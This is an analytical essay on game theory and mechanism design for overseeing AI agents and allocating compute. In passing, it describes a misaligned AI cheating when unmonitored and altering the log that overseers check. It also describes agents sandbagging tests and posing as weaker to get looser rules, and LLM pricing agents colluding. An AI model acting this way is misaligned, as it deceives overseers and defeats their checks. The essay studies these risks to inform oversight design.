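Experience corrects some false beliefs, but only about situations that arise. In a self-confirming equilibrium, which Fudenberg and David Levine defined in 1993, each player's strategy is a best response to beliefs that are correct about everything the player observes but may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) traces the idea to work by Battigalli in 1987 and notes that Kalai and Lehrer published a version called "subjective equilibrium", also in 1993.

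Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, but some self-confirming equilibria are not Nash equilibria. For example, a system that is certainly misaligned, with the payoffs in the table above, might wrongly believe that the overseer checks 30 per cent of its work. It then expects −0.2 from cheating, so it complies. The overseer correctly expects compliance and never checks. If the system cannot tell whether anyone has checked its compliant work, neither side sees anything that contradicts its beliefs, so the outcome is self-confirming. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the system would gain 1 by cheating. The outcome lasts only until the system cheats a few times by accident and finds that nothing happens. An overseer who looked only at the record would see perfect compliance and could not tell that it depended on the system's false belief.

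False pessimism can last in the same way. A developer that wrongly expects its rivals to race no matter what it does will never pause, so it will never learn that they would have paused too. Experiments can reveal such errors. For example, testers can occasionally give a system an apparent chance to cheat, though this works only if the system cannot recognize the test.

### Options that nobody listed

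Unawareness differs from uncertainty about a known option because an unaware player has not conceived of the option and so assigns it no probability, not even zero. A Nash equilibrium is defined by comparing each player's strategy with every alternative in the model, so it does not show whether a player would take an action that the model omits.

Suppose the overseer in the example has overlooked that the system can alter the log that checks rely on. A misaligned system that does this gets 1 whether or not the overseer checks, and the overseer loses 10 plus the cost of any check. At the calculated checking rate of 25 per cent, ordinary cheating yields 0 on average, so a misaligned system would always alter the log. With p at 50 per cent, the overseer would expect undetected cheating in 7.5 per cent of cases, but it would occur in 50 per cent. Such omissions are a practical concern because,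 in 2026, AI agents under test repeatedly acted outside the environments their developers intended.

An analyst can add a row called "something else", but must then invent its payoffs, and the result depends on them. Theorists have also questioned whether equilibrium makes sense here, because players who discover a new option are no longer in the game to which they had adjusted. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* therefore replaces an earlier outright rejection of equilibrium with a process in which the players revise their picture of the game after each discovery. A self-confirming equilibrium is possible once play no longer reveals anything new. Even then, there may be an unlisted option that nobody has had a reason to try.

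### Copies of a model that cannot talk

Researchers who write the rules of a game know its payoffs and options, so they can see whether AI agents play an equilibrium. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, gave such games to 13 language models. Two copies of a model played once, without communicating. Each copy was told that its partner was running the same model and that it should maximize its own reward. The games had seven basic structures and between 2 and 10 actions per player. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the symmetric Nash equilibrium with the lowest joint payoff.

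The two strongest models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 almost everywhere. Gemini reached 1 in five of the seven structures. The other 11 were smaller models that anyone can download, and their results depended heavily on the game. Most scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma, but several fell below −0.5 in anti-coordination games, where the players gain by choosing different actions.

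Models can get a positive score without departing from equilibrium. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and scores 1, so the models "beat Nash" by choosing the better of two equilibria. The prisoner's dilemma is more informative because defection is dominant, and GPT-5.6 Luna still scored between 0.47 and 0.60. It may have reasoned that its copy would choose as it did, or it may have cooperated out of habit. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because every model played only against copies of itself.

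Similar reasoning makes it harder for copies of a model to take different roles, and two copies that receive identical information have no reliable way to do so. GPT-5.6 Luna nonetheless scored at least 0.86 in the anti-coordination games. Its copies may have used a difference in their prompts, such as which of them was Player 1.

Coordination was much worse in games between two teams with four to six agents in total. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of these games to save money. When agents had two actions to choose from, eight of the other 11 models did worse than equilibrium in congestion games. With three actions, nearly all 11 did worse than equilibrium in nearly every type of game. So an operator should not assume that copies of a model will spread themselves sensibly over shared machines, even if pairs of them cooperate well.

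### Language models in the race game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play the race that Fernández Domingos and Han had run with people. Two copies of a model raced each other under a maximum setback probability of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers collected 60 individual records per model and compared them with records from 340 people. They also sorted the human records into four broad patterns of play and assigned each model's records to the nearest one.

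| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1 to 5 | Share in the player's most common pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% |
| People | 56% | 50% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% | 77–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano looks similar to people on these two measures, but it responded differently to its opponent's moves. In a statistical model of choices, the opponent's previous move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people and 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano.

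Pham and colleagues also compared the language models' choices with the predictions of an evolutionary model, in which players choose Unsafe 99 per cent of the time at the lowest risk, 98 per cent at the middle risk and 2 per cent at the highest. Claude Opus 5 comes closest to playing an equilibrium. It chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its overall rate of Unsafe choices was 33 per cent, so if the three risk groups were the same size, it mostly played Safe at the middle risk too. This would contradict the evolutionary prediction but fit the simpler table of payoffs for players who are always Safe or always Unsafe, in which mutual safety is an equilibrium at the middle and highest risks (60 and 90 per cent) but not at the lowest (10 per cent).

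A sentence in the prompt could outweigh these incentives. Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's appetite for risk, by contrast, had not predicted how they played.

Some models may not follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and older model, understood the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. They did not report this test for the seven models in the table, which may do much better.

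### Sharing a resource

Many experiments with language models use GovSim, a simulation in which agents harvest from a common pool, such as a lake of fish. In the version that *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes, the remaining stock doubles after each round, up to 100 units, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. In the original study, most groups of agents destroyed the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of those failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of extraction. But according to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), stronger reasoning did not consistently produce cooperation in related experiments.

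Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models by having groups of five agents write laws for their fishery as short computer programs and vote on them. When the lake could sustain a catch of 50 and the agents needed 35, the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5 per cent without laws to 75 per cent with them, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When the sustainable catch fell to 28, almost every group failed with or without laws.

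The agents often proposed laws to remove one member, which could have saved the others, but then voted those laws down. In a controlled comparison, a removal law passed 8 per cent of the time when a preview named the victim, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no effect. The gap remained when voters were shown the full code. The two laws differ in timing as well as presentation, so an agent that cared only about its payoff might also have treated them differently. In a separate test, Rehm found that changing one framing sentence could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. Some of those sentences appealed to duty or self-interest, which arguably changed the agents' goals.

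A simpler game gives a cleaner test. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, asked seven models to choose how many tokens, from 0 to 30, to take from a pool shared by four players. A player who takes x tokens when the group takes X in total earns

`x·(2.3 − 0.025X)`

At the Nash equilibrium, each player takes about 18.4 tokens and earns about 8.5. If each took 11.5, each would earn about 13.2, but any one of them could then raise its own earnings to about 20.7 by taking 28.75.

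Montero-Porras and colleagues filled in a default number and told the model it could change it, without altering the payoffs. On average, models chose each tested number more often when it was the default, including 26, which is neither the equilibrium nor good for the group. The effect was weaker when the prompt included the words "select whatever number you prefer". A model could follow the default strongly under one wording and hardly at all under another. The researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning in the OpenAI models, so the default might have less influence on agents that reason before answering.

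In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), Claude agents responded more to the description of a game than to its actual payoffs. They were told that they shared a stock that overuse could destroy, but the simulation granted every request in full, even beyond the available stock, and always restocked. No agent's choices could hurt another, and the only real danger was taking too little to stay solvent. The agents still held back, sacrificing their own solvency. Their restraint also kept them from discovering that heavy use was harmless, much as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

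### Prompts as strategies

If wording matters this much, it may be better to treat the prompt as the strategy. Quanyan Zhu (2025), in *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*, observes that an agent's owner picks a prompt rather than an action, and the model turns that prompt and the available information into a probability for each action. A reasoning equilibrium is a combination of prompts in which no owner can gain by changing only their own. By Nash's theorem, such an equilibrium always exists if each owner has finitely many prompts and may choose among them at random.

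In the original game between two developers, rushing is dominant, and mutual rushing gives each a payoff of 1. Suppose each developer instead delegates the decision to an agent, using one of two prompts. A "careful" prompt makes the agent test 90 per cent of the time, and an "ambitious" one makes it test 40 per cent of the time. A developer whose agent tests with probability a, against a rival whose agent tests with probability b, has an expected payoff of 3b + (1 − a). Each developer does better with the ambitious prompt whichever prompt its rival uses, so both choose it and each gets 1.8. Both agents then test 40 per cent of the time, which would not be an equilibrium if the developers could choose actions directly.

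Zhu proves that, against a fixed opponent, an owner restricted to prompts can never do better than one who can choose any probabilities. But in this example the restriction helps both developers, because neither can make its agent always rush. They lose that advantage once either developer finds a prompt that makes its agent always rush.

Zhu's rock-paper-scissors example wrongly gives the first player an expected payoff of 0.075 from the supposed equilibrium prompts. The stated probabilities give 0 for that pair of prompts and for every other pair, so every pair is an equilibrium and neither player has a reason to prefer one pair to another.

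Prompt-level equilibrium describes an owner's decision more realistically, but it makes forecasting harder. Nobody can list every prompt, so the problem of unlisted options returns. Forecasters also have to estimate the payoffs from experiments, which they may need to repeat whenever a developer updates the model.

### Whether a payoff function can still summarize behaviour

A defender of ordinary equilibrium analysis can reply that a payoff function can describe an agent that never calculates payoffs. Economists infer preferences from choices. If a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, the person behaves as if maximizing some function. A model that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma might put weight on its partner's payoff. The analyst can then include that weight in the model's payoffs and look for the equilibrium of the corrected game.

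Language models do well on some tests of consistency. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on an index where 1 means no contradictions, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. But each task involved only two goods, and later work found that assigning a model an expert role made its choices much less consistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) adds the condition that a model should be equally likely to choose an option whatever its label. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating such tests as diagnostics of a particular system, because results vary with the prompt and model version.

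Consistency on one task is in any case not enough. With enough freedom to choose the function, an analyst can explain almost any set of past choices, so the test is whether the function predicts new ones. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, provide the best evidence so far that it can. They used three models of about 30 billion parameters and three two-player games: one about contributing to a public good, one about avoiding a collective loss, and one about a shared resource. They assumed that a model values an outcome at

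`θₘ·[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ|X − Y| + θᵥE`

where X is its own earnings, Y its partner's and E an environmental effect. The weights θ measure its concern for money, for its partner's share of that money, for equality and for the environment. A second set of parameters allows for mistakes, short-sightedness and a habit of repeating the last action.

Abels and colleagues jointly estimated the weights and the mistakes from each model's choices in one game, then used the estimates unchanged to predict its choices in another. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as those that assumed the model followed its instructed priorities perfectly, so observing one game was about as useful for prediction as knowing the instructions.

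Simple questions about preferences were much less useful. In one-off choices outside the games, all three models weighted their partner's payoff about as much as their own, but in the games the estimated weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. The effect of instructions also varied between games. When the researchers told models to care only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight averaged 0.99 in the collective-loss game and 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

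These results support a limited form of the reply. Each game lasted at most five rounds and had only one description, and the model knew the rule its partner would follow. The models therefore did not have to form beliefs about an unknown opponent, which is the difficult part of Bayesian games. The support would be stronger if a function, once fitted, predicted choices in the same game under new wording and against partners that adapt, and also predicted how choices change when the payoffs change but the description stays the same. The experiments with defaults and with the harmless stock suggest that many current agents would fail at least one of these tests.

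For now, an analyst can reasonably fit a payoff function to a particular model with a particular prompt and use it in games close to those tested. An overseer could treat such functions as the possible types in a Bayesian game, with probabilities based on how well each one predicts. But a function fitted to choices from a fixed menu gives no estimate of how much the system would gain from an action outside that menu, such as altering the overseer's log.

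## Mechanism design and the allocation of compute

Mechanism design starts with a desired outcome and looks for a game that produces it, whereas game theory usually starts with a game and works out its equilibria. The designer can sometimes avoid guessing what the players want by choosing rules that make it in their interest to reveal it. Leonid Hurwicz began the field with work on how economies allocate resources, and he introduced the term "incentive compatibility" in the early 1970s.

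Computer time was an early application, and Ivan Sutherland described a futures market for it in 1968. In a set of papers from 1988, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed that programs themselves should buy and sell processing time and storage. People who work on computational markets usually trace the idea to them.

### Rules that reward honesty

A mechanism is a set of rules, chosen by a designer, that turns players' reports or actions into outcomes, payments or rewards. In a direct mechanism, each player simply reports its type, such as how much it values an hour of chip time. The mechanism is incentive-compatible if each player does best by reporting truthfully and, where asked to act, by acting as instructed. In the strictest version, honesty is a dominant strategy, and theorists call the mechanism strategy-proof. For every player i, true type tᵢ, false report tᵢ′ and set of reports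 t₋ᵢ by the others,

`uᵢ(g(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ), tᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(g(tᵢ′, t₋ᵢ), tᵢ)`

where g gives the outcome for each combination of reports. In the Bayesian version, the inequality only has to hold on average, given what the player believes about the others' types and assuming that they are honest.

The revelation principle lets a designer consider only direct mechanisms, in which each player reports its type, instead of searching through every possible auction, vote and negotiation. Given any mechanism with an equilibrium, in dominant strategies or Bayesian Nash, the designer can offer to play it on everyone's behalf. Each player reports a type, and the designer makes the move that this type would have made in the equilibrium. If a player lies, the designer makes the move of some other type. The player could have made that move itself in the original game, and it would not have gained. Honesty is therefore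 an equilibrium of the new mechanism, with the same outcome as before.

Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, points out two limits of the revelation principle. It guarantees an honest equilibrium but does not rule out dishonest ones, and its proof holds only if each player's move depends only on that player's own type. If the players know one another's types, their equilibrium moves may depend on everyone's types, and honesty may then not be an equilibrium. The players must also trust the designer, who learns everything they know and could use it against them.

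### An auction for chip time

Suppose an operator has two equal blocks of chip time, and each of three teams wants one block. Team A values a block at 10, B at 7 and C at 4. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, named after the three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973, gives the blocks to the teams that report the highest values. It charges each team the loss that its presence causes the others:

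`paymentᵢ = (best total value for the others without i) − (value the others get with i)`

Without A, the blocks would go to B and C, who would get 11 between them. With A present, B gets 7 and C gets nothing, so A pays 11 − 7 = 4. Without B, A and C would get 14 between them, and with B they get 10, so B also pays 4. C pays nothing. A gains 6 and B gains 3.

No team can do better by lying, because a winner's own report does not affect its price. A wins a block for 4 with any report above 4. If it reported less than 4, it would miss out on a block it values at 10. C could win by reporting more than 7, but it would displace B and pay 7 for a block it values at 4. As with difference rewards, each team's net gain equals what its presence adds to the total value.

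The teams did not have to forecast each other's reports here, but they would in an auction where the winner pays its own bid. Suppose two teams want a single block, and each thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. In the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each bids half its value. A team that values the block at 8 bids 4 and beats a rival that values it at 6 and bids 3, so the block goes to the team that values it more. But if the first team wrongly believes that its rival's value is at most 4, it expects no bid above 2, so it bids 2 and loses. In a VCG auction, it would report 8 whatever it believed about its rival.

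The revelation principle does not remove this weakness. The operator could ask both teams for their values and bid half of each value on that team's behalf, but honesty would then be a best response only for teams with the right beliefs about each other. A mechanism that works only in Nash or Bayesian Nash equilibrium needs the players to predict one another correctly. Novikov reports that Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris proved in 2005 that, in a wide class of settings where each player knows its own values, a rule works under all possible beliefs about the others only if honesty is a dominant strategy.

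### When good rules have bad equilibria

Even a strategy-proof mechanism can have equilibria in which players lie. In the auction for two blocks, suppose C bids 20, A bids 10 and B bids 0. A and C win and pay nothing. B would have to outbid A to get a block and would then pay 10, so it has no reason to change its bid. A and C have no reason to change theirs either, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, with a total value of 14 instead of 17.

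This equilibrium is fragile, because B would lose nothing by bidding its true value of 7, and C would then pay 7 for a block worth 4. But B would gain nothing either, so a bidding program that learns only from its own rewards might never switch to that bid.

Theorists distinguish between partial implementation, where at least one equilibrium gives the outcome the designer wants, and full implementation, where the equilibria give the desired outcomes and no others. This is similar to the difference between the price of stability and the price of anarchy.

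In 1977, Eric Maskin worked out which goals a designer can fully implement in Nash equilibrium when the players know one another's preferences but the designer does not. The goal must be monotonic, meaning that if it selects an outcome, and preferences then change without that outcome falling below any other in anyone's ranking, it must still select that outcome. With at least three players, monotonicity is also sufficient if no single player can veto an outcome that all the others like best.

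Maskin's condition shows why an operator usually needs payments. Suppose the goal is to give one block to the team that values it most, without using money. B values it at 10 and A at 5, so B should get it. If A's value rises to 12, A should get it instead. Yet nobody's ranking of the outcomes has changed, because each team still likes winning the block best. The goal is therefore not monotonic, and no mechanism without payments can fully implement it. Once outcomes include payments, the rise in A's value changes A's ranking, since A now prefers winning and paying 11 to losing and paying nothing.

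Mechanisms with several stages can implement goals that are not monotonic if the players reach a subgame-perfect equilibrium. But Novikov describes a later proof that such mechanisms have bad equilibria if there is even the slightest doubt about whether everyone knows everyone's preferences. Promised bonuses, like the one in Madmon and Tennenholtz's message-format example, can be a simpler remedy.

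### Fair shares without money

Many clusters have no prices. *DeepShare* (2026) reports that operators commonly divide shared GPU clusters into virtual clusters with fixed quotas, which are predictable but make it hard for one tenant to use another's idle chips. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that most AI developers use for training.)

A better rule for dividing a single kind of chip has been known for decades. Suppose three teams want 20, 50 and 60 of 100 chips and have no use for more. The uniform rule gives each team what it asks for up to a common cap, which here is 40, so they get 20, 40 and 40. The teams at the cap gain nothing by asking for more, and the first team already has all it wants. Yves Sprumont proved in 1991 that this is the only rule that is strategy-proof, treats teams alike and leaves no mutually beneficial swaps.

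Jobs also need memory and ordinary processors, in proportions that vary from job to job. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extends equal shares to this case. A user's dominant resource is the one it needs most of, relative to the total supply, and the rule equalizes users' shares of their dominant resources.

Suppose a cluster has 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory. Each of User 1's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, or 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so User 1's dominant resource is memory. Each of User 2's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, or 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so User 2's dominant resource is CPUs. If User 1 runs x tasks and User 2 runs y, their dominant shares are equal when 2x/9 = y/3. The CPUs run out first, when x + 3y = 9, which gives x = 3 and y = 2.

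| | CPUs | Memory | Tasks | Dominant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 3 | 12 GB | 3 | 2/3 of memory |
| User 2 | 6 | 2 GB | 2 | 2/3 of CPUs |
| Unused | 0 | 4 GB | | |

Splitting the cluster in half would have let User 1 run only 2.25 tasks and User 2 only 1.5. Under the actual allocation, neither user envies the other, since User 1 could run only half a task on User 2's share and User 2 only one on User 1's. Lying about needs does not help. If User 1 claims to need 5 GB per task, it reaches a given dominant share with fewer tasks and gets 2.57 CPUs, enough for only 2.57 tasks. If it claims to need 3 GB, it gets 3.6 CPUs but only 10.8 GB, enough for 2.7 tasks.

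The rule assumes that users need their resources in fixed proportions and that the scheduler can redivide them often. Training jobs fit neither assumption well. *THEMIS* (Mahajan, Singhvi and colleagues, 2019) reports that the median task on one company's GPU cluster ran for about 3.75 hours, so a new job could wait a long time for its share. Some jobs also ran much faster on four GPUs in one machine than on four spread over several. An operator told the researchers that asking users to "play nice" had failed because some ignored the rules and dominated the capacity.

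Their scheduler, Themis, measured how fairly it treated a job by dividing its finishing time in the shared cluster by its finishing time alone on an equal slice of the cluster. It leased GPUs for limited periods. When leases ran out, the jobs that were furthest behind bid for the free GPUs by reporting how each possible bundle would change this ratio. Let a job's speed be the inverse of the ratio. Themis found the allocation that maximized the product of the bidders' speeds, then gave each bidder i only a fraction of its allocation:

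`cᵢ = (product of the others' speeds with i) / (product of their speeds without i)`

Suppose two identical jobs bid for 8 GPUs, and their speeds rise in proportion to the GPUs they get. The product of their speeds is highest when each gets 4. Either job would get all 8 and run twice as fast if the other were absent, so the fraction for each is 1/2 and each receives 2 of its 4 GPUs. The remaining 4 GPUs go at random to jobs that did not bid.

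Themis withholds GPUs instead of charging money. A job's final speed is its speed in the full allocation times the fraction of that allocation it keeps. This equals the product of all the jobs' speeds in the full allocation divided by a number that the job's report cannot affect. Themis already maximizes that product, so a false report cannot raise the job's speed. The argument is exact only if halving a job's GPUs halves its speed, which is not quite true of jobs that are sensitive to placement. It also covers only a single auction, and a job may still get into more auctions by exaggerating how far behind it is.

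Mahajan and colleagues replayed a company's workloads and found that the Themis scheduler was at least 2.25 times as fair as existing schedulers, by their own measure of fairness, and used the cluster 5 to 250 per cent more efficiently.

### Efficiency, envy and honesty

Clusters now often mix old and new chips, and a new chip speeds up some jobs much more than others. Dominant resource fairness does not suit these clusters, because a job can run on either kind of chip and does not need both. In *Optimal Resource Efficiency with Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, Mo, Xu and Lau (2024) proved that no rule for sharing such a cluster can be envy-free and strategy-proof and also achieve optimal efficiency, meaning the highest total speed that the fairness condition allows.

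Their example has one slow GPU and one fast one. User 1's job runs at speed 1 on the slow GPU and 2 on the fast one, while User 2's runs at 1 and 4. Giving User 2 the whole fast GPU would maximize total speed, but User 1 would envy that share. The most efficient envy-free rule gives User 1 the slow GPU and a quarter of the fast one, which is just enough to remove the envy. User 1's job then runs at 1 + 2/4 = 1.5, the same speed it would have with User 2's share.

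If User 1 claims that the fast GPU triples its speed, User 1 again appears to envy User 2. The rule must then raise User 1's share of the fast GPU to a third, which raises User 1's true speed to 1.67 but lowers total speed.

| Rule | User 1's speed | User 2's speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each GPU to each user | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Highest total | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Highest total without envy | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
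| The same, after User 1 claims a speed-up of 3 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 4.33 |
| Equal speeds | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The same, after User 1 claims a speed-up of 1 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 3.8 |

A second theorem shows that no scheduler can combine optimal efficiency, strategy-proofness and a guarantee that nobody does worse than with an equal slice of the cluster. Mo and colleagues therefore let operators choose between maximizing total speed without any user preferring another's allocation, for when users are honest, and maximizing total speed with everyone's speed kept equal, for when users may cheat. Under the second option, User 2 in the example loses a third of its speed and does worse than it would with half of each GPU.

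The second option also offers limited protection, because Mo and colleagues define strategy-proofness only as protection against users who overstate their speed-up, and a user can gain by understating it. If User 1 claims that its job runs no faster on the fast GPU, the rule compensates it with 60 per cent of that GPU, and its true speed rises from 2 to 2.2. Users choose the sample job on which the scheduler measures speed-ups, so they could submit a job that makes poor use of the fast GPU. The narrow definition strengthens the impossibility theorem, since even this limited protection is incompatible with the other goals, but it weakens the claim that the scheduler is strategy-proof. In tests on 24 GPUs, the scheduler raised total training speed by up to 32 per cent compared with earlier schedulers.

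### A market in use at Google

Google allocates several hundred thousand AI chips through an internal market, which *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes. Company managers set the total purchasing power of each business unit, and each unit hands out credits to its teams. A team ranks its jobs by priority and can set a maximum price, and software bids on its behalf. About once a minute, the market sets a price for each type of chip so that demand equals supply. A team gets the number of chips it wants or the number its bid will buy, whichever is smaller.

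Suppose three teams want 80, 50 and 10 of 100 chips of one type, and bid 120, 60 and 40 credits. At a price of 2 credits per chip, the first two teams can buy 60 and 30 chips, and the third buys only the 10 it wants, so all 100 are allocated. This is proportional-share bidding, except that no team gets more chips than it wants.

Prices let teams show when they need chips most. Schemes that give each team an allowance of chip-hours can't do this, as an example from Sivan and colleagues shows. Two teams share two chips over two periods. One has an urgent job in the first period and the other in the second, but both can use chips at any time. A scheme based only on the number of chips requested splits them evenly in both periods. If each team had both chips when its job was urgent, each would get almost twice as much value.

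For one popular chip type, the market kept 93 per cent of its chips busy, compared with 75 per cent in a conventional pool of similar size. Jobs that ran only because chips happened to be free took up about 6 per cent of the market's chips and 33.5 per cent of the conventional pool's. The system's builders reported these figures, and nobody assigned teams to the two pools at random. The figures also don't measure how valuable the work was. Still, the market has thousands of daily users, so it is much stronger evidence of practicality than a replay of old workloads.

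Sivan and colleagues prove that the market's allocation is Pareto-efficient, but their proof assumes that teams can predict future prices and that none is large enough to affect them. A team that can affect prices can gain by bidding less, as the large user did in the earlier example of proportional-share bidding, so the market is not strategy-proof. The result also takes the distribution of credits as given, so managers still decide whose work counts for more.

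They also describe ways to cheat. The market charges only for jobs that run, so a team could submit a huge job that is unlikely ever to start, and design it to fail at once if it does. The job would raise prices for everyone else at no cost to the team. A business unit could also issue many credits, let its teams save them, and then issue far fewer so that the savings rise in value. Google's policies forbid intentional disruption, a safeguard that a market between rival companies would lack.

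With VCG payments, the impossible job would no longer raise anyone else's price. But every job would then have its own price, and users would find it hard to understand why two similar jobs cost different amounts. Google chose one price per chip type, giving up some protection against manipulation in exchange for rules that users can understand.

### Limits on what rules can achieve

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to rules that choose one of at least three outcomes when players may rank the outcomes in any order. If every outcome can win, the only strategy-proof rule, meaning one under which no player ever gains by misreporting their ranking, is dictatorship, in which one player's favourite always wins. So if three teams vote on which of three clusters to build, and the rule lets any cluster win without making one team a dictator, a team can sometimes gain by voting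 falsely.

Designers can avoid the theorem's result by assuming that players have only certain kinds of preferences. VCG auctions assume that each player's payoff is the value it places on the outcome minus what it pays. Taking the median of the players' requests also works if the options lie on a line and each player likes an option less the further it is from the player's favourite. Suppose three teams want to reserve 10, 20 and 60 per cent of a cluster for safety tests. If the operator takes the average, 30, the third team can raise it to about 43 by asking for 100. No team can move the median, 20, closer to its own favourite by misstating what it wants.

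Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that, when players' values can vary freely, every efficient strategy-proof mechanism uses payments of the VCG type, which do not in general add up to zero. The three teams in the auction pay 8 in total. If the operator returned the money in equal shares, C could bid 6 instead of 4, raise the total to 12, and increase its refund from 2.67 to 4. To keep bids truthful, the money has to go to someone outside the auction, which is easy if the operator sells compute commercially but harder if the teams own the cluster together.

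The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem (1983) shows that if a buyer's and a seller's values are private and their possible ranges overlap, no mechanism can make every worthwhile trade happen without either a subsidy or forced participation. Suppose a block of chip time is worth 4 to the firm that holds it and 7 to another firm. VCG payments would charge the buyer 4 and give the seller 7, so an outsider would have to supply the missing 3. The theorem holds even for mechanisms that only have to work in Bayesian Nash equilibrium, so rival firms that own their chips will sometimes fail to trade when they should. Google avoids the problem for shared chips by keeping ownership and distributing credits. The problem shrinks in markets with many participants, because each one has less influence on the price.

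The auctioneer may also cheat. A and B cannot see C's sealed bid, so the auctioneer could claim that C bid 6 and collect 12 instead of 8. Novikov cites a proof by Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li that a revenue-maximizing auction cannot be simultaneously sealed-bid, strategy-proof and safe from this kind of undetectable cheating. An open auction with rising prices is strategy-proof and safe, but takes longer.

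Finding the best allocation may also take too long when jobs need particular combinations of chips. A job on 64 chips may need a connected 4 × 4 × 4 cube, and 20 different blocks of chips make more than a million possible packages. VCG payments keep bidders honest only if the operator finds the best allocation. If the operator uses a shortcut instead, a bidder may gain by lying. Novikov reports that in one broad class of package auctions, when a fast strategy-proof mechanism learns bidders' values by asking about one package at a time, the fraction of the best total value it can guarantee shrinks with the square root of the number of items. A fast method that isn't strategy-proof can guarantee a constant fraction. A similar result for scheduling was proved in 2023. If n machines have different owners, and only the owners know how long each job would take, the best deterministic strategy-proof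 mechanism can take n times as long as necessary to finish all the jobs.

Strategy-proofness protects only against lies by a single player. Suppose a training run that needs both blocks of chip time is worth 10, and two small teams each value one block at 2. With honest reports, the large run's owner gets both blocks and pays 4. If both small teams report 10, they win a block each. Each pays nothing, because the reported value to everyone else is 10 whether or not that team takes part. The true total value falls from 10 to 4. Neither team would gain by returning to an honest report on its own, so honest bidding is not coalition-proof. A single owner could do the same with two accounts, or with two copies of one bidding agent.

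Bidders may be able to collude without agreeing on a plan. Novikov cites experiments in which language models that set prices for competing sellers charged above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Simpler learning programs had done the same before them.

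## Mechanism design for AI agents whose goals and abilities are unknown

The operator of a chip auction does not know what each team would pay, but it does know that a team can only submit a bid. Someone who deploys an AI agent may know neither what the agent wants nor what it can do, and the agent acts on the world as well as sending reports. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends mechanism design to this case. It covers only how such agents respond to incentives, not how AI systems work internally, so "preferences" can be shorthand for consistent choices under a given prompt.

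### Honesty and obedience together

An agent's type has four parts: the actions it can take, its payoff from each action in each state of the world, its beliefs about the state, and the quality of the information it will receive before it acts. The agent knows its type and makes a report. The mechanism answers with a plan, which specifies an action for each piece of information the agent might receive, and with a schedule of rewards. The agent then gets its information and acts. Its total payoff is

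`u(a, θ) + r(report, a, θ)`

where a is the action, θ is the state, u is the agent's own payoff and r is the designer's reward. A reward of minus infinity stands for a prohibited action.

Bergemann and colleagues count as a report any conduct before deployment that the designer uses to set the rules, such as test scores, interviews or behaviour during a trial period. A system that scores below its ability is therefore misreporting, whether or not it planned to. If developers retrain the systems they catch misbehaving and keep the rest, they can select for systems that behave well only when watched.

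The framework's central assumption is that an agent can deliberately fail a test it could pass, but cannot pass a test beyond its ability. Each type of agent can therefore claim to be only those types whose tests it could pass. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied partly verifiable reports of this kind in 1986.

With this restriction, a version of the revelation principle still holds, but each agent's best choice must now be to follow its plan as well as report honestly. Checking honesty and obedience separately is not enough, because an agent can combine a lie with disobedience. A strong agent might pose as a weak one to get looser rules, then use them to do something the weak agent could not have done.

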